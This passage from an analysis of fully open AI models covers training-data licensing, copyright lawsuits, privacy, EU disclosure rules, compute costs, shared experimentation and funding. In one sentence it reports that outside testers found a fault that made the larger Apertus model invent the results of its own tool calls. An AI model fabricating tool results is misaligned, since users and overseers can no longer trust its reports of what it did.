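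The provider's terms are a separate problem. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), on a small Turkish model, lists open licences for its public datasets but notes that its generated data remains subject to the terms of the companies whose models wrote it. Such restrictions are easy to lose track of. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil model, reports that an audit of the project's data found 37 lines rewritten by Claude in breach of the project's own rule, though none of them are in the released model's data. The project had also used a Tamil translation of the instruction dataset Alpaca. The translation's licence allows commercial use, but the original's allows only non-commercial use. An open licence on a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that everyone whose work went into it agreed to those terms.

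A stricter standard would require every model that wrote training data to be fully open too. The Hugging Face rewriting experiment shows that this is already practical for pretraining text, since its best rewriter was fully open. The requirement would reduce performance much more in post-training, where the teacher's ability matters and the best fully open teachers are far weaker than the best open-weight ones. Allowing open-weight teachers, but requiring developers to name them and publish the teachers' output, seems a reasonable compromise.

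Distillation is also better for following the frontier than for leading it. A student model can beat its teacher on particular tests, especially if it learns from several teachers or continues with reinforcement learning. But a developer that relies on other companies' models has to wait for their release, generate data with them, and train on it, so it will lag behind, though the lag could be short and stable. To match the frontier on the same date, it would need data that the strongest available models can't supply, from its own experts, environments or users.

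## Why most developers keep their training data private

The companies that hold this kind of data publish almost none of it, and most also withhold the ordinary web text they train on. They rarely explain why. When OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's dataset in 2023, it cited competition and safety and didn't mention copyright. But stated motives are weak evidence, since a company that feared lawsuits would be unlikely to say so. Better evidence comes from what developers withhold when only one reason applies, and from what happened to those who did publish.

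### Copyright, and the extra risk of publishing

Nearly all modern books and most web pages are under copyright, so every large developer takes some legal risk by training on them. Publishing the data adds to that risk, as happened with Books3. In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser posted the text of about 197,000 books from a pirate site so that independent researchers could train on the kind of data he thought OpenAI had. EleutherAI included it in the Pile, a public training collection. In early 2023, Meta's paper on its first Llama model listed Books3 as a source. Authors sued Meta that July, tracing the data from Meta's paper to the Pile and then to the pirate site. The same summer, a Danish anti-piracy group got the host to take Books3 down. In October other authors sued several companies and EleutherAI over Books3, but later dropped EleutherAI from the case.

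The lawsuit *Bartz v. Anthropic* also began with Books3, which Anthropic had confirmed using as part of the Pile. The authors learned only after suing that the company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and that the settlement won approval in July 2026. Anthropic had to pay even though it kept most of its data private, but the authors needed something public to start from. A published dataset gives every copyright owner a list to search for their work.

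Copyright damages could easily bankrupt a nonprofit. In the US, a court can award at least $750 for each infringed work that its owner registered in time, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If all of Books3 qualified, the minimum would be about $148 million. At the rate Anthropic paid, the total would be about $590 million.

A ruling that developers can legally train on copyrighted work wouldn't settle whether they can publish it. Copyright owners control distribution as well as copying, and a free copy of a book can replace a purchased one, which a model usually can't. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta on training but left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other users while downloading them.

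### Where the courts stand

As of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). The main rulings in the US and Europe follow.

| Case | Court and date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | US district court, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use; keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
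| *Kadrey v. Meta* | US district court, June 2025 | Training was fair use, because the authors hadn't shown that it harmed their market |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | High Court, London, November 2025 | A model that stores no copies of its training images is not itself an illegal copy |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Munich regional court, November 2025 | A model that has memorized song lyrics contains copies of them |
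| *Kneschke v. LAION* | Hamburg appeals court, December 2025 | A nonprofit could copy photographs to build a public dataset |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | US appeals court, Third Circuit, September 2026 | Training a rival legal search tool on Westlaw's summaries was not fair use |

Fair use is the US rule that excuses some unauthorized copying, depending on its purpose, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both 2025 decisions depended on the evidence before each judge, so they don't protect developers in general.

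*Ross* is the first US appeals ruling on AI training. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Ross Intelligence, a startup, hired contractors to write about 25,000 training memos for a legal search engine. The contractors took many of their questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of points in court opinions. Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner, sued, and the district court found it beyond reasonable dispute that 2,243 headnotes had been copied. Ross argued that its users saw only public court opinions, never a headnote. The appeals court replied that Ross and Westlaw used the headnotes for the same purpose, helping lawyers find relevant law, and that Ross meant to replace Westlaw. The copied headnotes were only 0.08% of Westlaw's total, but this didn't help Ross. The court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying," unlike necessity,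 and Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Ross's system generated no text, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasized this. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, still argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the reasoning threatens chatbot developers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court did "a disservice to fair use". Mills reads the ruling most broadly, as denying fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. Brinsa reads it more narrowly, as finding market harm because Ross was building a direct substitute.

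If Mills is right, the ruling is worse for fully open developers than for closed ones. A closed developer can buy a licence to train, but a fully open one would also need permission to publish the data, which costs more and may not be for sale.

European law is somewhat more favorable to them. Since 2019 the EU has let people copy works they can lawfully access for automated analysis, unless the owner has opted out, and owners can't opt out of analysis by research organizations. In the Hamburg case, a photographer objected that LAION, a German nonprofit, had downloaded his picture to check it against its caption. The lower court treated the download as scientific research, partly because LAION gave its dataset away, and the appeals court upheld the result. But LAION published only links and captions. Germany's research exception lets scholars share copies only with a limited group, such as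 collaborators or reviewers.

### Contracts

A licence to train on an archive rarely includes permission to publish it, because the owner wants to sell it to other developers too. Google, for example, reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. Nobody would pay that if an earlier customer had put the posts online. Contracts are therefore a good explanation for why developers withhold data they buy, such as the German news corpus that keeps Soofi S from being fully open, but they can't explain why a developer would withhold text it collected from the open web or refuse to list the sites it came from.

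### Personal data

Privacy alone is reason enough not to publish some data. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, replacing their names with numbers. Reporters identified one woman from her searches within days. AOL withdrew the file, but people had already copied it. Chat records are more revealing than searches, and removing names probably wouldn't hide who wrote them.

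Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold web text, which is already public, but privacy law still applies to it. In July 2026, the EU's data protection board opened a consultation on draft guidelines confirming that EU privacy law covers scraping for generative AI, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). That law lets people ask a company to erase their data. A developer can delete a page from its own servers, but not from copies of the dataset that others have downloaded.

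### How Apertus publishes anyway

The Apertus team has tried to handle all three problems while keeping its data public. Xu and colleagues exclude datasets with non-commercial, research-only or share-alike licences. They also extended their retroactive opt-outs to images and audio. In one large collection of web pages with images, they would have lost about 96% of the data by keeping only sites whose robots.txt they had on record. They instead removed only sites known to have opted out, which discarded about 2% but treats the absence of a known opt-out as consent. For datasets that record only where an image was hosted, they say they can't apply opt-outs.

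The licence checks also give limited assurance, because a licence on a web corpus usually covers the collection but not the pages in it. To make the model less likely to memorise and reproduce long passages from those pages, the team leaves a random subset of tokens out of the training loss.

Most of the data is hosted by its original providers, and people download it from them using the team's list of versions. This leaves most of the legal risk of distribution with companies such as Hugging Face and Nvidia. But if one of them takes a dataset down, as happened to Books3, nobody will be able to repeat the run exactly.

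Deletion is the hardest part because removing someone's details from a dataset doesn't remove them from a finished model. The project accepts data-protection requests, and the first version's model card advised users to download a filter every six months that would block personal data people had asked the team to delete. No such filter existed at release. Xu and colleagues don't claim that any of these measures are legally sufficient.

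### Competitive advantage and free riders

Most developers keep private even things they made themselves, such as the coding tasks their staff write and the proportions of their training mixture. Competition is the obvious reason. Copyright and privacy don't explain it, because the company owns the tasks and the proportions contain no one's text.

In a January 2026 Interconnects interview, *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, the Nvidia vice president says his team runs many expensive experiments to work out how to blend its datasets, and is happy for others to use the results. Nvidia can share them because, in his words, "the model is not the thing that runs our business". Companies that sell access to their models would be helping their rivals if they published such results.

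Competition is a less convincing reason to withhold filtered web text, because good open substitutes exist. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that all the large developers pretrain on essentially the same public material and may be reluctant to admit it. If so, publishing the list of sources would tell competitors little, although developers might still benefit from hiding how they filter and mix the data.

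Competitors use the data that others publish. AMD built Instella-MoE partly on data from Nvidia, its direct competitor in AI chips. Xu and colleagues report that in the third stage of pretraining for Apertus 1.5, which used higher-quality data, about 46% of the text came from Hugging Face's collections, 22% from Nvidia's and nearly 10% from the Abu Dhabi institute's. The Apertus team names its sources, but closed developers can use the same datasets without telling anyone. Anthropic, for example, could have used the Pile without ever confirming it, as it eventually did.

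The usual reply is that publishers get something back, in corrections, users and talent. There is some evidence for each:

- **Corrections.** The Apertus team took FineWeb2, Hugging Face's multilingual web corpus, and built a better quality filter for it. Their first version covered 20 languages and the new one covers the 100 with the most text. They published the result, so Hugging Face can use it. AMD's and Anthropic's use of other people's data doesn't seem to have produced anything comparable for the publishers.
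- **Users.** Lambert says in the interview that when his team at Ai2 redid its post-training, Nvidia was one of the few developers whose data it looked at. As a chip seller, Nvidia gains even when someone who trains on its data never uses Nemotron.
- **Talent.** In 2006 Nvidia's chief scientist visited Berkeley to promote CUDA, the company's programming system. Catanzaro, then a graduate student, tried it, and he traces his own involvement with Nvidia to that visit. CUDA is software and not data, so this is only an analogy.

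Much of the outside help that open projects receive doesn't depend on open data. Before the release of Apertus 1.5, about 50 engineers from 15 organizations tested the models and found faults, including one that made the larger model invent the results of its own tool calls. They were testing the weights, so an open-weight developer could have got the same help. The argument that openness brings outside help is strong for Nvidia and for research institutes, which want their work used, but weak for a company whose only product is the model.

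### What a dataset might reveal

Developers may also worry about what outsiders would find, such as benchmark contamination, where the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Anyone can see that MixtureVitae includes practice problems from the school maths test on which it did so well, and discount the score accordingly. Buyers can't do that with a closed model. No company has given this as its reason, though, and it's hard to test while the data is private.

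The evidence about illegal material is stronger. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION's public dataset of nearly six billion image links and confirmed that more than 1,000 led to images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline and reissued it in August 2024 after removing 2,236 links. Companies that had scraped the same sites privately may well have held the same images, but LAION faced the scandal. The dataset improved because it was public, which helped others but perhaps not LAION.

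A dataset can also show that a developer trained on a rival's outputs in breach of the rival's terms. The EU now asks developers to disclose some information about their training data.

### The EU's public summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training data. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

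The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers must disclose, which is far less than their full training data.

| Kind of data | What the EU summary requires | What a fully open release provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones | The exact versions, to download |
| Scraped websites | Crawlers, dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The pages |
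| Licensed data | Very little | The data, or no licensed data |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | The data |
| Records of product use | Minimal information | The records, if any |
| Text written by models | Names of models on the market; a description of others | The text |
| Mixture | Total size of each type, such as text or images, in one of three broad ranges | Exact proportions |

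Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 of them. The Commission left out individual works and the data mixture to protect trade secrets. The European Federation of Journalists complains in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) that the result is too weak to help authors enforce their rights.

Developers were slow to comply. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press) reported early in 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin has tracked the summaries since then. It had found 39 by early August, and its list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80. AIAL grades transparency and usefulness separately, using a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of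 Training Content for GPAI models*. The first Apertus got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, Apertus 1.5 got B+ and A+, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family got B and C+. GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, and Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+.

AIAL also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The true number is probably higher, because the list contains no Kimi or Qwen models. Many of the listed models are from 2026, so the extra time allowed for older models can't explain most of the list, although a blog post, *EU AI Act training transparency*, argues that it explains most developers' missing summaries. A more plausible explanation is that a new model may count as a version of an older one. Open Future warned about this loophole in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, and AIAL acknowledges that it might cover Sol if Sol shares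 a base model with GPT-5.6 Luna, which has a summary.

What developers leave out of their public summaries suggests why they keep their training data private. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most named Common Crawl without saying which of its many versions they used, and none mentioned the sources at issue in current lawsuits. A list of domains would show publishers whom to sue but wouldn't help a competitor much in building a better model. Fear of copyright claims therefore seems a better explanation for the omissions than trade secrets, which the template already protects.

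### What a change in the law could remove

Legislators could remove most of the copyright problem, but only if they dealt with publishing the data as well as training on it. A clear rule that training is legal would make developers more willing to list their sources, but it wouldn't let them post the text. Japan probably comes closest to allowing publication. Its 2018 copyright reform permits any use of a work for data analysis if the purpose isn't to enjoy the work itself, and lawyers generally read this as covering the sharing of training datasets. The law excludes uses that unreasonably harm the copyright owner, so it might not protect a dataset like Books3.

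Legal risk seems to have delayed Nvidia's publication of training data without preventing it. Authors sued the company in March 2024 over older models whose documentation named the Pile, but it began publishing large pretraining datasets in 2025. When Lambert told Catanzaro that this was a legal risk for any company, Catanzaro agreed that openness took courage and said Nvidia had been "a little gun-shy" before. Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to publish, and companies without one would probably still withhold their data if the legal risk disappeared.

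Contracts would remain a barrier, because no legislature is likely to require data sellers to allow publication of what they license. If one did, sellers would raise their prices or stop selling. Privacy law could give developers clearer rules for web text, but it should keep preventing the publication of medical records and private chats.

The remaining reason is competitive advantage, which only a duty to publish could override. Such a duty would have the most effect if it covered the tasks and demonstrations that companies make or buy for post-training, since those have the weakest open substitutes. Companies would object that they'd be paying for their rivals' data, and some would spend less on data as a result. The EU considered the trade-off in 2025 and chose to protect trade secrets.

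## What a frontier model costs in computing and staff

A developer that solved every legal problem with publishing its training data would still have to pay for chips and skilled staff. Fully open developers have far less money for both than the companies at the frontier. The size of the gap depends on which costs one counts, because the final training run is usually a small part of the total cost of a released model.

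### The final training run

Few developers publish what a run cost, but outsiders can estimate it from the amount of calculation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. The cost estimates assume 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for an Nvidia H800, which can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

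Olmo 3 32B is a good test of the formula because Ai2 published the number of chip-hours it used. Pretraining took about 1 × 10²⁴ operations. At 25% utilization that is 1.2 million chip-hours, or $2.4 million at $2 an hour. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the run used about 1.05 million hours on H100s, which have the same peak speed as the chips assumed in the estimate.

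The table applies the formula to other models. For the three more open ones, it uses the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 55 billion active parameters and 20 trillion pretraining tokens for that model. Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, and lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

| Model | Released | Operations | Cost at 25% utilization and $2 an hour | Range |
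| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 1 × 10²⁴ | $2.4 million | $1.3–5.9 million |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | $15 million | $8–37 million |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | October 2026 | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | $16 million | $9–40 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $150 million | $80–370 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $1.1 billion | $0.6–2.8 billion |

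Each range runs from the most favourable combination of assumptions to the least favourable, and its top is almost five times its bottom. Some errors also differ between models. Nvidia trained Nemotron mostly in a four-bit number format, which lets its newer chips do more operations per second, so the $15 million estimate is probably too high. GPT-5 and Grok 4 may have cost more than the formula gives, because chips run less efficiently in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

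The estimates show that Apertus and Nemotron both took much less computing than the closed models, but they are too rough to show which of the two took more. Even if Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 were three times too high, GPT-5 would still have taken about 20 times as many operations as Olmo 3.

The gap also grows quickly for a developer with a fixed budget. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold, while the chip performance a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold. After two years, a project with the same annual budget can buy about 2.2 times as much compute as before, but frontier models use 25 times as much, so the gap has widened by a factor of 11.

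Extrapolated to December 2026, these growth rates suggest that a frontier run now uses roughly 6 × 10²⁶ operations and costs $0.8 billion if the starting point is GPT-5, or roughly 5 × 10²⁷ operations and $6.6 billion if it is Grok 4.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that the lower figure is more realistic, at least for Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. If research and development took $5 billion to $6 billion, and final training runs made up 10% to 23% of that, as Denain and Wu found at other companies, then Anthropic's final runs in those six months cost $0.5 billion to $1.4 billion in total.

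Total spending is rising even faster than the cost of a training run. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

Large buyers may also pay lower prices. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that computing bought on short commitments "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure. A university project with a three-year grant can't sign contracts like that, so if it rents chips, $2 an hour may be too low an estimate.

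### Why the final run is the smaller part of the bill

Before the final training run, a developer has to find out which data mixture, architecture and settings work. Some experiments fail because of a bug or a crash, and others run correctly but show that the idea wasn't worth using. The developer may also train models that it never releases.

Morrison and colleagues measured the computing used to build Olmo 3, which has 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, each in a reasoning version and an instruction-following version. The final runs for all of these models took 1.49 million chip-hours. Development, including experiments, failed runs and tuning, took 6.85 million, or 82% of the total of 8.34 million.

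Development's share varied a lot by stage. It was lowest in pretraining, at 68.5%, because the final run was so large. In the next stage, which continues training on carefully chosen data, development took 97.5%, because Ai2 tried many mixtures and the final run on the chosen one was short. In reinforcement learning, it took 91% to 93%.

Adding stages therefore raises the development share. Morrison and other researchers earlier put that share at about 50% for models that Ai2 built mainly by pretraining. A pipeline like that needs one main round of experiments, while Olmo 3 needed at least six.

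The 82% leaves out 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, which Ai2 used to generate training examples. Those chips are slower than H100s, so adding their hours to the H100 hours would be misleading. Measured by estimated carbon emissions, which track electricity use, the final runs made up about 16% of the whole effort.

Commercial companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

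| Developer | Period or project | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours, or $13–25 million | 17.8% |

The MiniMax figure is uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the final-run cost, and its estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. In a more extreme case, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that training the final versions of Moshi, a speech model, took less than 4% of the computing, while designing and tuning the architecture took 71%.

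Denain and Wu's figures are shares of spending, while Ai2's is a share of chip-hours. Final runs would make up a larger share if measured in operations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Still, in all these cases most of the computing goes into development, which companies usually leave out of the training costs they announce. DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million for its V3 model covered only the final run. At Ai2's ratio, the full cost would have been about $31 million.

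### What laboratories could save by sharing experiments

If most of the money goes into finding out what works, laboratories that publish their findings could save each other much of the cost. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) makes this argument for Ai2's own approach, saying that exploration makes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. In *How open model ecosystems compound*, Lambert (2026) thinks something like this already happens in China, where detailed technical reports let laboratories skip experiments their competitors have done.

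Suppose a programme costs C, of which 82% is exploration, and N laboratories share the exploration perfectly while each does its own final run. Each then pays

0.18C + 0.82C/N

Five laboratories working together would each pay 0.344C, about a third of the cost of working alone. For a programme the size of Olmo 3, each would need about 2.9 million chip-hours instead of 8.3 million. Five is a realistic number because Ai2, the Apertus team, the Institute of Foundation Models, AMD and Marin have all released substantial fully open models since 2025.

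Not every result will be useful to the others. If only a fraction s of the exploration carries over, and each laboratory has to do the rest itself, the cost becomes

C × [1 − 0.82 × s × (1 − 1/N)]

| Laboratories | Cost to each if all the exploration carries over | Cost to each if half does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00C | 1.00C |
| 2 | 0.59C | 0.80C |
| 5 | 0.34C | 0.67C |
| 10 | 0.26C | 0.63C |
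| Unlimited | 0.18C | 0.59C |

Whether results carry over matters much more than how many laboratories take part. Five laboratories that can use all the shared results each save more than an unlimited number that can use only half. The exact exploration share matters less. With MiniMax's 77% in place of 82%, five laboratories would each spend 0.38C, and with OpenAI's 90% they would each spend 0.28C.

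If exploration takes 82% of the budget, the formula implies that sharing that work can make the budget go at most 5.6 times as far, because each laboratory still pays for its own final run. Laboratories could avoid this limit by training one model together, which would cost five of them 0.2C each. Lambert thinks a consortium may eventually be the only affordable way for open models to compete at the frontier. But he says Chinese laboratories haven't agreed on a common base model because each fits its model closely to its own chips, data and software, all of which change quickly.

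### Why the real saving would be smaller

The formula assumes that laboratories divide the experiments among themselves, but nobody assigns them, so two teams may test the same idea. Some development work is also specific to one laboratory, such as diagnosing why a run keeps crashing on its cluster. Lambert points out that companies tend to take open tools and improve them privately, and that in May 2026 no truly open recipe existed for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixtures of experts.

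The Chinese companies offer a rough test of how well sharing works. If five laboratories shared perfectly, final runs would make up 52% of each one's bill, because 0.18 is 52% of 0.344. Final runs made up 12% of Zhipu's bill and 23% of MiniMax's, although both companies can read each other's reports and those of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. This is only weak evidence that sharing works poorly, since a company that saves money on experiments may spend it on more experiments.

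Results from small experiments also have to hold for larger models. They predict fairly well which dataset will be better for models up to 7 billion parameters, but other results change with size. Nvidia tested the effect of its four-bit number format by switching Nemotron 3 Ultra to a more precise one at three points in training. The four-bit format reduced quality less than it had in earlier tests on smaller models, though it had still worked in those. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that some inventions, such as the architecture behind all current language models, help more as training compute grows. A laboratory that runs only small experiments could therefore discard a valuable invention.

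The experiments whose results transfer best to other models are probably also the cheapest, which further limits the saving. Nvidia checked its new legal data by training a model with 3 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens, and the model's average score on a set of legal tests rose from 65 to 75. By the usual approximation, this took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a three-thousandth of Ultra's pretraining run. Another developer could repeat the test for a few thousand dollars. Learning the result of an experiment near full size would save far more, but there are fewer of those, and they depend more on the details of one model.

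Sharing also takes time. A laboratory has to finish its work and write it up before others can use it, and they then need perhaps three months for a training run. At current growth rates, frontier training compute rises by about 50% in three months. Even the full saving for five laboratories, a factor of 2.9, equals only about ten months of growth in training costs. Sharing for every new generation of models would preserve that advantage, but each member's budget would still have to grow as fast as everyone else's.

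Closed laboratories can also read the open results. Suppose a closed laboratory spends ten times as much as each of five open ones. If the open laboratories share their results perfectly, each of their budgets is worth 2.9 times as much, and the gap falls from 10 times to 3.4 times. If the closed laboratory can also use all the published exploration, and none of it duplicates its own work, the gap is 4.3 times. Even then, the open laboratories keep most of their gain from sharing. Lambert expects closed laboratories to benefit less than this, because they are usually some months ahead and already know much of what the open ones find.

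Open laboratories also benefit from the work of closed ones. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) argues that if Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, as American companies allege, then open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Epoch AI guesses that this kind of training, called distillation, reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but doesn't eliminate it. It also cites an academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The example shows that copying a known result can take few resources, but also that it takes months even for a system much smaller than a frontier language model.

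Sharing could do more to close the gap with companies like MiniMax and Zhipu than the gap with OpenAI. Olmo 3 cost $13 million to $25 million, roughly a tenth of what MiniMax or Zhipu spent on research computing in a year, so a two- to threefold saving would bring a fully open laboratory noticeably closer to such companies. OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost at least 200 times as much as Olmo 3, and spending at the frontier has grown a great deal since.

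### Talent

It is easier to buy chips than to hire people who can train a good model with them. In November 2026, a podcast host asked Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, why nobody had spent a few billion dollars to make an open model better than Kimi or DeepSeek. He answered, "It's not money, it's talent, man" (Lambert, 2026, *Open-source AI without Jensen*).

Patel argues that most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and that about a hundred startups share the rest. As evidence, he says that DeepMind, Meta and xAI have regularly fallen behind Chinese laboratories despite spending more. He considers Moonshot about as skilled as the American laboratories and lacking only computing power. Lambert agrees and adds the example of Nvidia's Nemotron team, which had ambition and strong people but, in his view, hasn't yet met its goals.

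These examples are good evidence that money isn't enough. Grok 4 is the largest known training run, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably inefficient for its size. Apertus also fell short of Chinese models trained with similar compute, though skill is only one possible reason. The examples don't show that talent is enough without money, and Patel doesn't claim it is. He thinks an American project would need an advantage in scale to win.

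Chinese laboratories show that a strong team doesn't have to be large or paid at American rates. MiniMax had fewer than 400 employees when it filed to go public. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for purchasing power, the American companies still pay about twice as much. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 nevertheless followed OpenAI's o1 within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and o1 about ten times as many, though it calls the o1 figure a guess.

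Patel seems right about the United States, but part of the shortage he describes comes down to salaries. An American nonprofit hires from the same pool as Anthropic and OpenAI, which can pay more, and Lambert is one of several people who left Ai2 in 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot hire mostly in China, where they compete less directly with American salaries. A Swiss university or an institute in Abu Dhabi may face a level of competition somewhere in between.

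Salaries are a much bigger problem for a small project than for a large one. A 2024 Epoch AI study estimated that hardware made up 47% to 67% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, and research staff made up most of the rest. Computing has since become the larger cost at every company with usable accounts. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* finds that Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu each spend more on computing than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined.

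A fully open laboratory would spend $35 million a year to employ 100 researchers at $350,000 each. That is about twice the cost of all the computing for Olmo 3, but only a third of what Anthropic spends on computing in a day. Experienced researchers cost far more than $350,000 a year each, and 100 junior ones couldn't replace them.

Publishing everything only partly relieves this shortage. A new team can learn from Ai2's recipe which settings worked without running many experiments itself, but the recipe helps less when the team's own run starts to go wrong. Partway through training, Nemotron 3 Ultra became unstable, and Nvidia's engineers had to work out whether the four-bit format was the cause. They ruled that out by repeating part of the run in the more precise format and seeing the same instability. People learn to do this by working on large runs, and few fully open projects have had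 enough computing to offer that experience. A funder who gave such a project ten times as many chips would therefore probably also have to pay for people who had already used that many elsewhere.

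## Who has paid for fully open models, and why

Anyone who funds a fully open model pays for chips and experienced staff and then lets competitors use the results. A few funders have done this anyway, including a billionaire's estate, several governments and two chip makers. Their reasons largely explain how much they spent, how much of the data they wanted published, and how long the money lasted.

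### Ai2 and Paul Allen's money

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, started Ai2 in Seattle in 2014 to do AI research for the common good. His company Vulcan funded it, and his estate took over the funding after he died in 2018. Ai2 received an overall annual budget, which suited a project like Olmo because the team could publish everything without having to show a return.

Ai2's main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions and launched publicly in August 2025. In March 2026 GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, citing unnamed people, reported that the foundation was replacing the annual budget with a process in which Ai2 proposes projects, and that it would probably favour practical uses of AI over building open foundation models. A spokesperson for the foundation said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same"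 and that the foundation was still working out its strategy.

Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, said something similar on the record when chief executive Ali Farhadi resigned that month. He told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether donations were best spent trying to keep pace. His doubts look reasonable. American private foundations usually have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. For this foundation, which has $3.1 billion, that would be $155 million, and it also funds bioscience and environmental work. Anthropic spends an estimated $108 million a day on computing, a rate that would use up all of the foundation's assets in about four weeks.

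Later in March Microsoft hired Farhadi and three other Ai2 leaders, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo. By mid-May GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, among them the core of the Olmo team. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures", and ten people is about 5% of its staff, but it lost several of the few people who have run large training projects.

It's hard to tell how much the change in funding contributed to Farhadi's departure. Hilf said the two of them had been discussing the move for about six months, so the talks began soon after the foundation's launch. That timing fits the funding explanation, but Farhadi also wanted to work at the largest scale, and Microsoft's team has billions of dollars for computing, so he might well have left even if Ai2 had been better funded.

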